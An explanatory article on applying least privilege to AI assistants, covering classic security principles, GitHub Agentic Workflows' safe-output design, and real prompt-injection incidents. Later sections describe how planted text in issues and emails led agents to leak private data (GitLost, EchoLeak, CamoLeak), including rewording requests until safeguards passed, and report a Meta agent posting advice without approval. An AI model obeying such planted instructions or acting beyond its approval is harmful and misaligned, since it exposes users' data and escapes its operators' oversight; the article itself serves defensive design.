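# Least privilege for AI assistants, and reviewing their safeguards when they gain new ways to act

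## What least privilege asks of an AI assistant

Least privilege is the computer security rule that a program or user should have only the permissions its job requires. A program that prints invoices needs to read the order records but not delete them. Whoever installs it therefore withholds permission to delete, so a fault in the program can't wipe out the records. Engineers apply the rule even to good programs, because nobody knows in advance which programs will go wrong.

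AI assistants raised few questions of this kind when their large language models (LLMs) only produced text, which a person read before deciding what to do. Developers then began adding integrations, which give an assistant tools and data from another system, such as mail or a payment service. Some of those tools came with action rights, meaning permission to change something outside the conversation by publishing, configuring or transacting. Applying least privilege to an assistant means asking which action rights its job needs, and an assistant whose job is to draft and advise may well need none.

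An online shop might use an assistant to draft announcements for its website and mailing list, propose price changes, and recommend refunds for customers who complain. To do this, the assistant reads the product catalogue, order records and customers' mail. Mistakes in any of this work can hurt the shop (a wrong refund loses money), but the assistant doesn't need to publish announcements, change prices or pay refunds itself. The shop can leave those actions to an executor, a separate component that acts once someone has accepted a proposal.

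### The principles of 1975

The standard statement of least privilege comes from Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, which explains how to protect information stored in a computer from unauthorised use or modification. The paper lists eight design principles, and Levchenko was still showing the original page to students of computer security in *Principles* (2017).

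Least privilege is the sixth of Saltzer and Schroeder's eight design principles. It says that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The main reason is that an accident or error then does less harm. They also gave a second reason, which is quoted less often: when someone suspects misuse of a privilege, there are fewer programs to audit. If a wrong price turns up on the shop's website and only one component can change prices, the staff know where to start looking.

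Their principle of fail-safe defaults, which they credit to E. Glaser in 1965, denies access unless a request meets conditions the designer has listed. This makes mistakes easier to notice. If the designer leaves out a permission, a legitimate request fails, somebody complains, and the designer fixes it. If the designer instead relies on a list of prohibitions and leaves one out, a request that should have failed goes through, and ordinary use may never reveal the gap. For an assistant, a short list of tools it may use is therefore safer than a general-purpose tool with a list of forbidden uses.

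Two more of the eight principles apply to assistants. Complete mediation requires a check of authority on every access to every object. Reusing the result of an earlier check is suspect, because the authority may have changed since. Separation of privilege favours a lock that needs two keys, so that "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to open it. One way to apply this to an assistant is to let it propose actions and have something else carry them out.

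Saltzer and Schroeder offered these principles as lessons from experience, not as proven results, because nobody at the time had a complete method for building large systems without security flaws.

### The confused deputy

Giving a correct program a permission can make it dangerous, even if its code doesn't change. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true story" of this happening at Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) dates the events to 1977.

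Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can execute. The compiler was stored in a system directory, and the operators gave it permission to write files there so that it could save statistics about how people used the programming language. The company's billing records were also in that directory. Customers could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one customer who had learned the name of the billing file entered that. Because the compiler had permission to write in the directory, the operating system opened the file, and the compiler wrote over the billing records.

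Hardy then considers the obvious fixes and finds none satisfactory. The compiler could refuse to write into other directories, but customers had good reasons to want output there. It could refuse to write into its own home directory, but some people had legitimate access to it. It could refuse the billing file by name, but the directory held other sensitive files, and someone would have to revise the compiler each time a new one appeared. The code for debugging output was originally correct, but Hardy writes that "it became wrong when we added home files license", the permission to write in the home directory.

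He argues that the problem arose because the compiler drew authority from two sources, the customer who ran it and the operators who installed it, and could not indicate which one it was using for a given file. Security engineers now call permissions that work this way ambient authority. Lecture slides from Purdue University describe it as authority that is "automatically exercised, but not selected". The program supplies a name and an operation, and the system allows the request if any permission the program holds covers it.

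Tymshare first tried a system call that let a program switch between its two authorities. Some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy's preferred remedy was the capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder may access the object named on it. Under that scheme the customer hands the compiler a ticket for the output file in place of a name, and a customer with no right to the billing file has no ticket to hand over. (Whether this really differs from keeping a list of authorised users beside each file was a live dispute. Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, count the supposed equivalence of the two among the myths of their title.)

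If the shop's assistant held the shop's permissions while reading customers' mail, it would be in much the same position as the compiler, handling outsiders' text with the shop's authority. Semgrep expects AI agents to multiply confused deputies "at superhuman rates" and recommends capabilities as the solution. Semgrep seems right about the problem, but capabilities would probably solve only part of it for an assistant. In Hardy's scheme, the compiler's own code would choose the statistics capability for statistics and the customer's capability for debugging output, the same way on every run. In an assistant, the model would make that choice, and the model is the component that a stranger's text can mislead. A capability that covers refunds on only one order usefully prevents refunds on all the others, but the model can still misuse it on that order.

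### From generated text to an effect

A language model only outputs text, so it needs other software to change a price in the shop. The developer first gives the model a description of the available tools. To use one, the model writes a tool call, a request in a fixed format that names the tool and fills in its details, such as a product number and a new price. Software around the model recognises the format and runs the corresponding operation. To do this, the software connects to the catalogue system and presents a credential, a key or token that identifies the caller and determines what the caller may do. The catalogue system checks that the credential covers price changes, then updates the price.

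The catalogue system receives only a valid credential and a well-formed request, so it cannot distinguish a sensible price change from a mistake by the model or from one prompted by instructions a stranger planted in an email. The right to change prices therefore depends on the credential and the surrounding software, and the shop can withhold it there. If the credential only permits reading, the price will not change, however many price-setting requests the model generates.

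Limiting a credential is safer than leaving it broad and instructing the model not to misuse it. A developer can write "never change a price without approval" into the model's instructions, and on most days this may work, but the model receives that instruction as text alongside text from everybody else. In a prompt injection, the model treats text in the material it reads as an instruction. For example, a customer could end a complaint with a fake staff note, claiming that the refund has already been approved. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports advice from OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit foundation that publishes ranked lists of software risks. OWASP tells developers to assume that someone will eventually get past the model's instructions, and to limit what the model may do and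 where its outputs may go.

The evidence on how often this happens is less clear than the advice. For its 2026 list of risks in LLM applications, OWASP compared a vote among practitioners with records of real incidents. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's account of the list, reports that OWASP collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. Practitioners voted prompt injection the top risk, but it would have missed the top ten on incident count alone. OWASP explains that teams fight injection hard, so fewer successful attacks reach a public database. That could be true, but the count would also be low if the attacks were simply uncommon, and public vulnerability databases are hardly a random sample of what goes wrong.

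Even without attackers, ordinary mistakes are a reason not to rely on the model's good behaviour. Here the same comparison gave the opposite result. Practitioners ranked misinformation (false or unsupported output that looks credible) near the bottom, but it was near the top in the incident record. That category also includes cases where people simply believed a wrong answer, so the count doesn't measure wrong actions alone. But when output drives a tool call, "a wrong answer turns into a wrong action", as OWASP puts it in a passage that Invicti quotes. Suppose the shop's assistant misreads an order for 3 kettles as an order for 30 and calculates the refund accordingly. A member of staff has a chance to notice the error if the assistant can only recommend refunds, but if it holds a payment credential with no further check, the shop pays out the wrong amount.

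### When the model chooses the steps

With a conventional program, someone can read the code, list the files and operations it uses, and grant only those. Tymshare made the mistake of giving its compiler write access to a whole directory, when it could in principle have granted access to a single statistics file.

Nobody can draw up the equivalent list for an assistant. Suppose a member of staff asks the shop's assistant why complaints about a certain kettle have doubled. The model might read the complaints and then the order records on one run, and check the supplier's product page and the courier's delivery log on another. OWASP GenAI Security Project's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* explains that the developer may let the model choose tools at run time, based on the prompt or its own earlier output, and that the system typically calls the model repeatedly, feeding in the results of previous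 calls. So the permissions the job requires aren't yet determined when somebody has to set them.

One response is to grant the assistant everything that any task might need. Each task then runs with much more access than it needs, and a misled model can misuse the excess. Granting very little means the assistant keeps stopping because it lacks access, and staff who are tired of this have good reason to ask for broader permissions. Narrower scopes (the named sets of operations that a credential authorises) and permissions that expire can ease this dilemma, but they don't remove it.

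It is hard to predict what the model will need to read, but the shop can decide before the first run whether the job includes paying people. A refund recommendation might draw on any of a dozen records, and the assistant never needs to send money to make it. Reading has its own dangers, above all leaks. Still, it is much easier to draw a line in advance between reading and acting than between one record and the next, which is a good reason to settle the action rights first.

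### Excessive agency

OWASP's term for the failure to apply least privilege here is excessive agency. The 2025 entry defines it as the weakness that lets unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated model output lead to damaging actions, whatever made the model malfunction. OWASP GenAI Security Project traces it to three root causes:

- Excessive functionality: the tool can do things the work doesn't call for. A developer wants an assistant to read documents from a repository and picks a third-party tool that can also modify and delete them.
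- Excessive permissions: the account behind the tool is too powerful. A tool for reading a database logs in with an identity that can also insert, update and delete records.
- Excessive autonomy: a high-impact action goes ahead with no independent check. A tool deletes a user's documents without asking the user to confirm.

OWASP's example shows how the causes combine. An assistant summarises a person's incoming mail, using a tool that can also send messages. An attacker sends an email containing hidden instructions, and the assistant searches the inbox for sensitive information and forwards it to the attacker. A tool that could only read mail, a read-only credential, or a rule that the user must press "send" on every message would each have stopped this. Only the last depends on the user reading the assistant's draft. OWASP also lists activity logs and rate limits, but only as ways of reducing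 the damage. Google's guidance for app developers, Android Developers' *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities*, gives largely the same advice, recommending few tools, each with a narrow function, and human approval for high-impact operations.

Excessive agency ranked sixth on the 2025 list. In the OWASP GenAI Security Project's (2026) announcement of the 2026 edition, Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity says it is "now number three", and Infosecurity Magazine also reports that it rose from sixth to third. According to Invicti, the practitioners' vote makes up three-quarters of the ranking and incident data one-quarter. The new rank therefore mostly reflects informed concern and does not measure how often assistants do harm. Bargury says this is the risk where expert opinion and the incident data match most clearly. Invicti says the same of sensitive information disclosure in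 one part of its account and of excessive agency in another.

In an OWASP example similar to the invented shop, an assistant that recommends purchases needs only to read the products table, and the database should enforce that limit through the permissions of the account the tool uses. The shop's assistant needs somewhat more access, since refunds involve order records and customers' mail, but it can do all its work with read-only accounts. OWASP also warns about tools that a team tried during development and stopped using but never disconnected. If the shop once tested a tool that posted announcements directly, that tool may still be on the assistant's list, and its credential may still work.

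## Letting the assistant propose while something else acts

If the shop's assistant has only read-only accounts, some other component has to publish the announcement or pay the refund. The assistant outputs a structured proposal, meaning a record with named fields that software can check. The executor reads the record, checks it and acts on it, and only the executor holds the credential for the action. A proposed refund might look like this:

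```json
{
  "action": "refund",
  "order": "4182",
  "amount": "24.00",
  "reason": "Kettle arrived with a cracked lid"
}
```

A paragraph of advice would be harder to check than the record. If the assistant wrote that the shop should "refund this customer for the kettle", someone would have to work out which order it meant and how much to pay. A second language model could do that, but a stranger's text could mislead that model too. With the record, ordinary code can look up order 4182 and compare the amount with what the customer paid. The reason is still free text, so the executor should save it for staff to read but should not act on it.

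### Privilege separation

Programmers used this design, called privilege separation, long before language models. They split a program into a large part with few permissions and a small part with the dangerous permissions, and the two exchange messages. OpenSSH, a widely used program for logging in to remote computers, works this way. The processes that handle network connections run without special privileges because they read whatever strangers send. A separate process carries out the few operations that need those privileges.

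An attacker who takes over a connection process gets that process's permissions and can send requests to the privileged process. If the privileged process carried out every request, separating the two would give no protection. The protection therefore depends on how strictly the privileged process limits the requests it carries out.

The executor, the program that carries out the assistant's proposals, can be short, ordinary code that a person can read and test, which is a big advantage over the model. But if a shop's executor pays any refund the assistant proposes, it gives the assistant the right to pay refunds, no matter where the shop keeps the payment credential.

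### How GitHub Agentic Workflows divides the work

GitHub hosts software projects, and its GitHub Actions service runs automated jobs in response to project events, such as a bug report. GitHub Agentic Workflows adds to these jobs what GitHub calls an agent, which is an AI model and the software that runs it. The agent might investigate the bug and propose a fix.

An ordinary GitHub Actions job would be a bad place to run an AI agent. GitHub's *Under the hood* explains that everything in such a job normally shares one trust domain, so any process on the machine can read the access tokens stored in environment variables and configuration files. A misled agent with a command line could find those tokens and post them in a public bug report. GitHub therefore designed its system on the assumption that the agent will try to read and change things it shouldn't, and will abuse the channels it is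 allowed to use.

The job that runs the agent gets a token that can read the project but can't change it. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), a working draft, requires this. Credentials for writing must stay in later jobs, and the agent must not be able to reach them through environment variables, leaked files or any other route.

GitHub runs the agent in its own container, an isolated environment on the machine, behind a firewall that allows connections only to listed internet addresses. The agent needs a token to call a language model, and some of its tools need credentials, but GitHub keeps these secrets in other containers. A proxy holds the model token and forwards the agent's requests to the model. A gateway holds the credentials for tools that connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for giving models access to tools.

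This stops the agent from reading the tokens, but not from using the services they give access to. GitHub's *Security Architecture* warns against treating the model proxy as a barrier to arbitrary code already running inside the agent's container, presumably because that code can also send requests through the proxy. GitHub also compromised on isolation because coding agents need compilers and other programs from the host machine. It gives the agent read-only access to the machine's files and covers selected folders with empty ones.

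To change something on GitHub, the agent makes a tool call for one of the operations that the workflow's author has allowed, which GitHub calls safe outputs. The server that receives the call can't reach GitHub's API. It checks the call's format and adds it to a file, and the changes wait until the agent has exited. The server returns an identifier to show that it recorded the request, but the operation may still fail. GitHub's *Safe Outputs* warns that the calls request real actions and "are not previews".

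Waiting lets the later checks look at all the requests together, and an agent that has exited can't reword a refused request. The file travels through GitHub's artifact storage, where one job can leave files for another. The specification forbids network connections and shared folders for this step, on the grounds that artifact storage provides access control, keeps an audit log and makes tampering evident.

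**Filters on type, number and content.** After the agent exits, ordinary software checks its buffered requests. For example, an author can permit comments but not code changes, or allow at most three proposed code changes in a run. Many operations have a default limit of one. The software also replaces links to unlisted sites with "(redacted)", removes hidden comments, and alters most mentions of people outside the project so that those people aren't notified. A request that breaks a rule fails, and the specification tells implementers to reject invalid operations instead of continuing with weaker protection. These filters can count and match patterns reliably, but they can't check whether a bug report is true.

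According to GitHub's *Threat Detection*, a separate AI job also runs before the write jobs. It reads the agent's output, its code changes and the original instructions, and looks for prompt injection, leaked secrets and malicious code. The writes don't go ahead if this job reports a threat or breaks down. Workflow authors can switch it off. By default it uses the same AI engine as the agent, and it reads text that an attacker may have influenced, so it may well share some of the agent's weaknesses. But it has no write permission, so an attacker who gets past it still faces the other filters.

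Whatever remains goes to a separate job that holds a write credential. The specification requires each such job to request only the permissions its operations need. For example, a job that files bug reports should be able to write bug reports but not code.

GitHub concludes in its account of the architecture that "even a fully compromised agent cannot directly modify repository state" (a repository stores a project's files and their history). This conclusion is based on the design, not on attack trials, and it covers only direct changes, since the agent still decides what to request. It also depends on the containers keeping the agent isolated and on somebody having allocated the tokens correctly. GitHub acknowledges that buffering and filtering don't protect against wrongly allocated permissions.

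The `id-token: write` permission lets a workflow request a short-lived token for signing in to a cloud provider such as Amazon's. As GitHub points out, this permission doesn't let the workflow change anything in the repository, and it doesn't require safe outputs. But the cloud provider's settings determine what the workflow can do there. If they grant broad access, a workflow that is read-only on GitHub could still delete the provider's servers.

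### One request from start to finish

Suppose the shop keeps its website's text in a GitHub repository, and staff request announcements by opening an issue, GitHub's name for a task or bug report. The relevant part of the workflow's configuration could be this short:

```yaml
permissions:
  contents: read
  issues: read
safe-outputs:
  create-pull-request:
    title-prefix: "Assistant: "
    draft: true
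    max: 1
    allowed-files:
      - announcements/**
```

The first block lets the agent read files and issues. The second lets it request a pull request, which is a proposed set of changes that others can inspect and then merge into the project. The agent can request one per run, which must start as a draft and may change only files in the announcements folder.

A staff member opens an issue asking the assistant to tell customers that the steel kettle will be back in stock on Monday. GitHub's *Compilation Process* describes the order of the jobs, and GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)* describes how the code changes are handled.

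1. A preparatory job cleans the text of the issue and checks that the compiled workflow is up to date.
2. The agent starts with its read-only token. The model reads the issue and some older announcements, writes a new file in its own copy of the repository, and calls the pull-request tool with a title and description. The server records the call.
3. The agent finishes, and software exports its changes as a patch, a file listing the lines to add and remove.
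4. The threat detection job reads the patch and the recorded call, and finds nothing wrong.
5. The write job confirms that the agent requested only one pull request and changed files only in the announcements folder. It fetches the latest version of the project, applies the patch to a new branch (a separate line of changes), and opens a draft pull request.
6. A member of staff reads the draft, marks it as ready and merges it into the main branch. The shop's website rebuilds itself from that branch, so the merge publishes the announcement.

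Suppose the issue quotes a supplier's email that contains planted text telling the agent to cut the kettle's price as well. If the prices are in another folder, the write job rejects the patch. The agent can't merge its own pull request, because the configuration doesn't include a merge operation. It also can't skip the draft stage, because GitHub treats the draft setting as a policy that the agent can't override at run time.

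Not every setting works like that. Safe outputs also include an operation for editing project planning boards. Its configuration requires the address of a board, but this doesn't restrict the agent to that board. GitHub describes the configured address as "for documentation purposes only", and the agent has to supply an address in each request. Workflow authors therefore have to find out which settings the executor enforces, because a setting that only documents something can look the same in a configuration file as one that restricts the agent.

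If a colleague edits the same announcement in the shop's files while the agent is working, the write job tries to combine the two versions. If it can't, it bases the pull request on the older version and leaves the conflict for a person to resolve. This works well for text, because nothing goes live until then. But an executor that pays refunds should refuse to pay if the order has changed.

The write job must also avoid becoming a confused deputy, like the Tymshare compiler that overwrote the billing file because a customer had named it. GitHub lets an agent attach a text file to an issue by giving the file's path. If the write job opened that path, a misled agent could name a file that only the write job may read, and the write job would publish it. To prevent this, the server on the agent's side reads the file with the agent's low privileges, and only within permitted folders. It then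 passes the contents to the write job, which never opens a path that the agent supplied.

### Publishing through drafts and protected branches

A pull request lets staff read a change, but this helps little if someone can change the main branch without one. A repository's administrators can prevent that by protecting the branch. GitHub then refuses changes that don't meet the conditions they set, such as an approving review from another person and passing automated tests. GitHub enforces these conditions when the change arrives, so they hold even if the workflow's own software has a fault. For instance, the write job that adds changes to an existing pull request normally checks first whether the branch is protected. If its token can't check this, the job logs a warning and continues, but GitHub still applies the rule.

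Approval should cover the text that goes live. Otherwise the assistant could add a sentence to a harmless announcement after someone approves it. Administrators can have GitHub discard earlier approvals when new changes arrive. They also need to make sure the approval doesn't come from the assistant. One safe output lets an agent submit reviews of pull requests, and those reviews may include approvals unless the author restricts them. GitHub recommends allowing only comments by default.

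Many website editing systems have this division built in, with one type of account that can save drafts and another that can publish them. The shop can give the assistant the first type. The shop's mailing list needs more care, because nobody can recall an email after sending it. The executor should store the exact text that a member of staff accepted and send that, rather than asking the assistant for a final version.

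### Configuration through plan and apply

Engineers who manage many servers often describe the setup they want in files and use a tool such as Terraform to make the servers match. Terraform's plan stage compares the files with what exists and lists everything it would create, change or destroy, and its apply stage makes the changes. An engineer can save a plan, ask a colleague to read it, and then apply that same plan. If Terraform's record of the servers has changed since the plan was saved, Terraform rejects the plan as stale.

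When an assistant edits the files, Terraform, which is ordinary software, shows the reviewer a plan of the resulting changes. Some settings can't change on a running server, so a one-line edit may cause Terraform to delete the server and build a new one. The model might miss this or leave it out of its summary, but the plan lists the deletion because Terraform calculates the plan from the files and the current state. The reviewer should therefore accept or reject the plan and treat the assistant's explanation as a comment on it.

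The two stages can use different credentials. Planning mostly requires read access and the apply stage needs write access, so the assistant's side of the system never needs the credential for changing servers. But Terraform files can name programs that run during the plan stage, so a misled assistant could write a file that does damage before anyone has reviewed the plan. The team should run that stage in an isolated environment, with no credentials that can change anything.

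### Payments through enter and release

Banks have a similar practice for business payments. One employee enters the payee and the amount, and the bank holds the payment. A second employee, using a separate login, compares it with the invoice and releases it. The bank's software prevents one user from doing both. The second check can catch typing mistakes as well as fraud by a single employee, provided that the second employee does check the invoice. Saltzer and Schroeder's separation of privilege works the same way: it requires two keys to open one lock.

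An assistant can enter the payments, preferably with a login of its own. If it uses an employee's account, the bank's records show that the employee entered them, and an investigator may not be able to tell which ones came from the assistant. Giving the assistant access to two employees' accounts, perhaps because both connected it to their browsers, would be worse. It could then enter a payment as one employee and release it as the other, and the bank's check would pass. The bank can only verify that two accounts took part, so the shop has to make sure the assistant can't use the account that releases payments.

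### The shop's three executors

The shop could apply these practices to its announcements, prices and refunds as follows.

| Action right | What the assistant emits | What the executor checks | Who holds the credential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing an announcement | The text, and the page or mailing list it is for | The destination is on the shop's list, and staff accepted this exact text | The publishing executor |
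| Changing a price | A product number and a new price | The product exists, its current price is still the one in the accepted plan, and the change is within the shop's limits | The catalogue executor |
| Paying a refund | An order number, an amount and a reason | The customer paid for the order, total refunds won't exceed that payment, and the executor hasn't already paid this proposal | The refund executor |

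Least privilege applies to executors as well as assistants. A single executor could do all three jobs, but it would need all three credentials, and a fault in its announcement code could then move money.

The executors get the important facts from the shop's own records, not from the proposal. The refund executor looks up what the customer paid and returns the money to the card they used. The assistant never specifies where the money goes. If it could, a customer's complaint could include instructions to pay a different account, and the assistant might copy that account number into an otherwise reasonable proposal.

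For price changes, a small program can do the job of Terraform's plan stage by listing each product's old price, proposed price and percentage difference. If the assistant misplaces a decimal point and proposes £3.50 for a £35 kettle, the list will show a 90% cut, even if the assistant's explanation describes a modest seasonal discount.

When the executor issues a refund, the connection can fail after the payment provider has sent the money but before the executor receives confirmation. If the executor tries again, the customer may get two refunds. The usual remedy is to give each proposal an identifier and have the payment provider reject a second payment with the same identifier.

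The assistant might also propose a refund together with an email telling the customer that the money is on its way. The shop shouldn't send the email if the refund fails. GitHub handles this sort of problem by letting one operation depend on another, so that the second runs only if the first succeeds. It doesn't undo the first if the second fails. The shop should do the same, with the refund first, because failing to tell a customer about a refund is a much smaller problem than promising one that doesn't arrive.

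### Acceptance by a person or by a rule

An executor acts on a proposal once it has been accepted, either by a person who reads it or by a rule that someone wrote earlier. According to GitHub's documentation, safe outputs in its system "may publish content, update metadata or merge pull requests automatically", and any review depends on the configuration and on other policies. InfoQ (2026), a trade publication, reported a stronger guarantee, that these controlled outputs keep all changes "subject to approval before being applied".

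GitHub's glossary defines safe outputs as "pre-approved actions". The workflow's author approves a type of operation before the agent has written anything. In the kettle example, a member of staff read the announcement because the shop had chosen a pull request and merged it by hand. If the shop had instead allowed the agent to post comments, the write job would have posted the agent's text once the automatic checks had passed, and on a public project anyone could then have read it.

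When a workflow doesn't configure any safe outputs, GitHub allows each run to create one issue by default. An author who wants the agent to change nothing has to turn this off.

GitHub chose this deliberately. The specification lists manual approval gates among the traditional strategies that "prove inadequate", because they create bottlenecks and defeat the purpose of automation. That seems fair for labels and bug reports, where a mistake does little harm and someone can usually reverse it, but less convincing for refunds and mass emails. GitHub lists a remaining risk that the agent will produce legitimate-looking but inappropriate content within the configured limits, and it suggests monitoring, anomaly detection and periodic review. These measures may catch a bad comment soon enough to matter, but they will often catch a bad payment too late.

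A team that wants a person to decide whether the assistant's proposals go ahead can protect the main branch, as above. It can also put the write credentials in a GitHub environment, a group of settings and secrets with its own access rules, and name reviewers who must approve a job before it can use them. Approval lets the job run, so reviewers have to read the buffered requests to know what they are agreeing to. For trials, GitHub offers a staged mode that shows what a workflow would have done without making changes.

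Asking for a review is weaker than requiring one. A workflow can assign a reviewer to a pull request, but GitHub cautions that a successful request doesn't prove that the repository's policy enforces human approval. GitHub also has an experimental operation that merges pull requests once they meet certain policy conditions. If those conditions are only automated tests, the operation can merge a change that no person has read.

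If the write job fails or threat detection blocks it, someone with administrator or maintainer access can still replay the saved requests. GitHub then applies all of them as if the original run had succeeded. This is useful after a false alarm or a network fault, but whoever starts the replay is accepting the whole batch and should read it first.

The shop might let a rule accept refunds of up to £20 and require a member of staff to accept larger ones. The rule can confirm that the customer paid £24 for order 4182 and that a £15 refund is within the limit, but not that the kettle had a cracked lid. A member of staff could ask for a photograph, but might review the fortieth request of the day less carefully. The executor's log should record which version of each proposal was accepted, and whether a person or a rule accepted it. If the log only records "accepted", the shop may later believe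 that a person checked a refund that only the rule accepted.

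## What an assistant can still do when it may only propose

The shop's assistant holds no action rights, but it can still cause harm when it is misled. It reads customers' mail and order records, and its output can do harm by appearing on a public page, starting another program, persuading a member of staff, or ending up in notes that the assistant reads on its next run.

### Private data in a public reply

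In July 2026 the security company Noma Security disclosed a weakness, which it named GitLost, in GitHub Agentic Workflows. According to InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026), the affected workflow answered issues in a public repository by posting comments, and its agent could also read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones. According to SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes GitHub Agentic Workflows to Prompt Injection*, Noma's researchers opened an issue that looked like a request from sales leadership, and the agent replied in a public comment with the contents of a private repository's README file.

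The agent changed nothing in the private repository. It used three rights that the workflow's configuration gave it: to read text from strangers, to read private files, and to post where strangers could see. Each is ordinary, but together they let a stranger ask for a private file and receive it. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI security, had called this combination the "lethal trifecta" a year earlier.

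This leak could only affect organisations where the workflow's author had added a personal access token covering other repositories, because an agent can't read them without one, according to GitHub's FAQ. Someone, or an automatic rule, also had to assign the issue, because assignment started this particular workflow. Noma omits these conditions when it says, in a passage SecurityWeek quotes, that an attacker only had to open an issue with an organisation using these workflows "and wait".

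GitHub had safeguards against such requests, but the researchers varied their wording until one version got through. The software that cleans the agent's output removes recognisable secrets and links to unlisted sites, but not plain sentences from a README file. Similarly, a scanner that GitHub (2025) added to its MCP server checks tool calls involving public repositories for credentials, so it could catch a leaked password but probably not a supplier's confidential price list.

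Noma compares prompt injection to SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers largely solved that problem by sending the text separately from the command. A commenter quoted by InfoQ objects that this fix isn't available for agents, because people write to an agent so that it will act on what they write. The objection seems right for any assistant that answers requests. Cleaning the input may stop some attacks, but the assistant still has to treat a stranger's text as a request in order to answer it.

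GitHub can also hide untrusted text from the agent. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes a filter that ranks each issue or comment by its author's relationship to the project and by whether a maintainer has endorsed it. In public repositories, the default setting lets through only merged work and content from trusted accounts, such as the project's owners and collaborators. That suits an agent that edits code, but one that sorts bug reports from the public has to read them, so GitHub tells people who build such workflows to lower the threshold. The shop would have the same problem because nearly all its customers are strangers.

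Narrowing what the agent can read works better. If the token covers only the public repository, no wording can make the agent reveal a private file. GitHub also has a setting that lists the repositories an agent may read, but by default the agent can read every repository the token can reach.

An organisation that lets an agent read private files and write elsewhere needs a rule that limits where the agent can write based on what it can read. GitHub Next bases its design on decentralised information flow control, a method of labelling data and checking where it goes. Each private repository has a secrecy tag, which an agent must carry to read it. The agent may then write only to destinations that carry all of its tags. For example, if the shop lets an agent read a private repository of supplier contracts, the agent must carry the contracts tag. If it then tries to comment on a public issue,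 which lacks that tag, software blocks the comment without having to judge its content.

This rule would stop the agent from posting even a harmless public comment, because the agent's tag shows what it may read, not what the comment contains. The workflow that Noma tested would have had to stop either reading private data or replying publicly. GitHub was not enforcing the rule when GitHub Next described it. Its system tracked private data but didn't block leaks, and GitHub Next warned that integrity filtering "cannot prevent leaks across repos".

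Noma itself asked only for a note in GitHub's documentation about the danger of sharing keys between repositories. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reported that GitHub hadn't added one. Forkast, a news site, later reported that GitHub had updated its documentation but issued no security advisory.

### Output that starts other software

In GitLost, data leaked through a comment that was meant to be public. Even an answer that only one employee sees can leak data if the software displaying it contacts other computers.

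An assistant that can only produce text can still leak private data through a chat window that displays pictures. If an answer includes the web address of a picture, the software may request the picture without waiting for a click. Web addresses can contain data, as the address of a search results page often contains the search terms. A misled model can therefore write an address with private data in it, and the request for the picture delivers that data to whoever runs the server.

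EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using an organisation's mail and documents. It let an outsider extract data without the user clicking anything. Reddy and Gujral report in *EchoLeak* that one crafted email was enough. The attack got past a classifier meant to detect planted instructions and a filter meant to remove links. Willison describes it as an extended form of an attack already seen in a dozen products, in which the model puts private data into a link.

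Aim Labs, the research group that found EchoLeak, reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, Microsoft finished its patch in May, and Aim Labs published in June. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* reports a severity of 9.3 on a standard ten-point scale, but no evidence of malicious use.

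GitHub fixed CamoLeak, a related flaw in its Copilot Chat, by turning off pictures in the chat entirely. BeyondMachines, a security news site, dates the fix to August 2025. Users can no longer see pictures in the chat, but nobody has to maintain a list of safe picture addresses or worry about ways around it. Links are still a risk, because a person can click one that contains private data. The shop could show links as plain text in its staff's chat window, or make only links to approved sites clickable.

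As with GitLost, the public evidence for both flaws comes from researchers' demonstrations, not known thefts. OECD's *GitHub Copilot Chat Vulnerability Exposes Private Code and Secrets* (2025) still classifies CamoLeak as an AI incident, citing "realized harm potential" among its reasons. Anyone counting incidents should check whether an entry records damage or a demonstration that it was possible.

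Code is another kind of output that can take effect without a further decision. Microsoft (2026) lists running tests as one of the jobs for GitHub Actions, and many projects test a pull request as soon as it arrives. Testing the proposed code means running it, so if the test job has access to a password, the code may be able to read that password before any reviewer has seen the change. The project should run those tests without secrets and with a read-only token.

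Merging a proposal can also run code. When staff merge an announcement, the shop's website rebuilds automatically. If the assistant could also edit the program that builds the site, merging its change would run the assistant's code with the build job's permissions. The rule that limits its pull requests to the announcements folder prevents this, but only if the files in that folder contain only text. Many website systems let a page include a script, which would run in every visitor's browser. The shop's build software should therefore remove scripts from announcements, because staff checking the wording may overlook one.

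### Advice that a person follows

An employee at Meta caused a serious security incident in March 2026 by following advice from an AI agent. The Information, which saw internal messages and an incident report, first reported it. One employee had posted a technical question on an internal forum, and a software engineer used an in-house agent to analyse it. The agent posted an answer on the forum without approval. Slashdot's *Rogue AI Triggers Serious Security Incident At Meta* quotes The Verge as reporting that the answer was meant only for the engineer.

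The advice was wrong. An employee acted on it, and sensitive company and user data became accessible to other employees not authorized to see it. ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* says the exposure lasted over two hours, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1471* says nearly two. Meta rated the incident "Sev 1", its second-highest internal level. A spokesperson confirmed the incident to The Information but said that "no user data was mishandled".

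This agent wasn't strictly limited to proposing, since it could post on the forum. Without that permission, its answer would have stayed on the screen of the engineer, who might have noticed the mistake but might equally have pasted the answer into the forum. The damage didn't depend on the agent having permission to change who could see the data, because the employee who followed its advice made that change.

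Attackers can also exploit an assistant's proposals. In one of the CamoLeak demonstrations that BeyondMachines describes, Copilot recommended a malicious package of ready-made code to unsuspecting developers. A developer who installed it would have run the attacker's code with the developer's permissions, which are often much broader than the assistant's.

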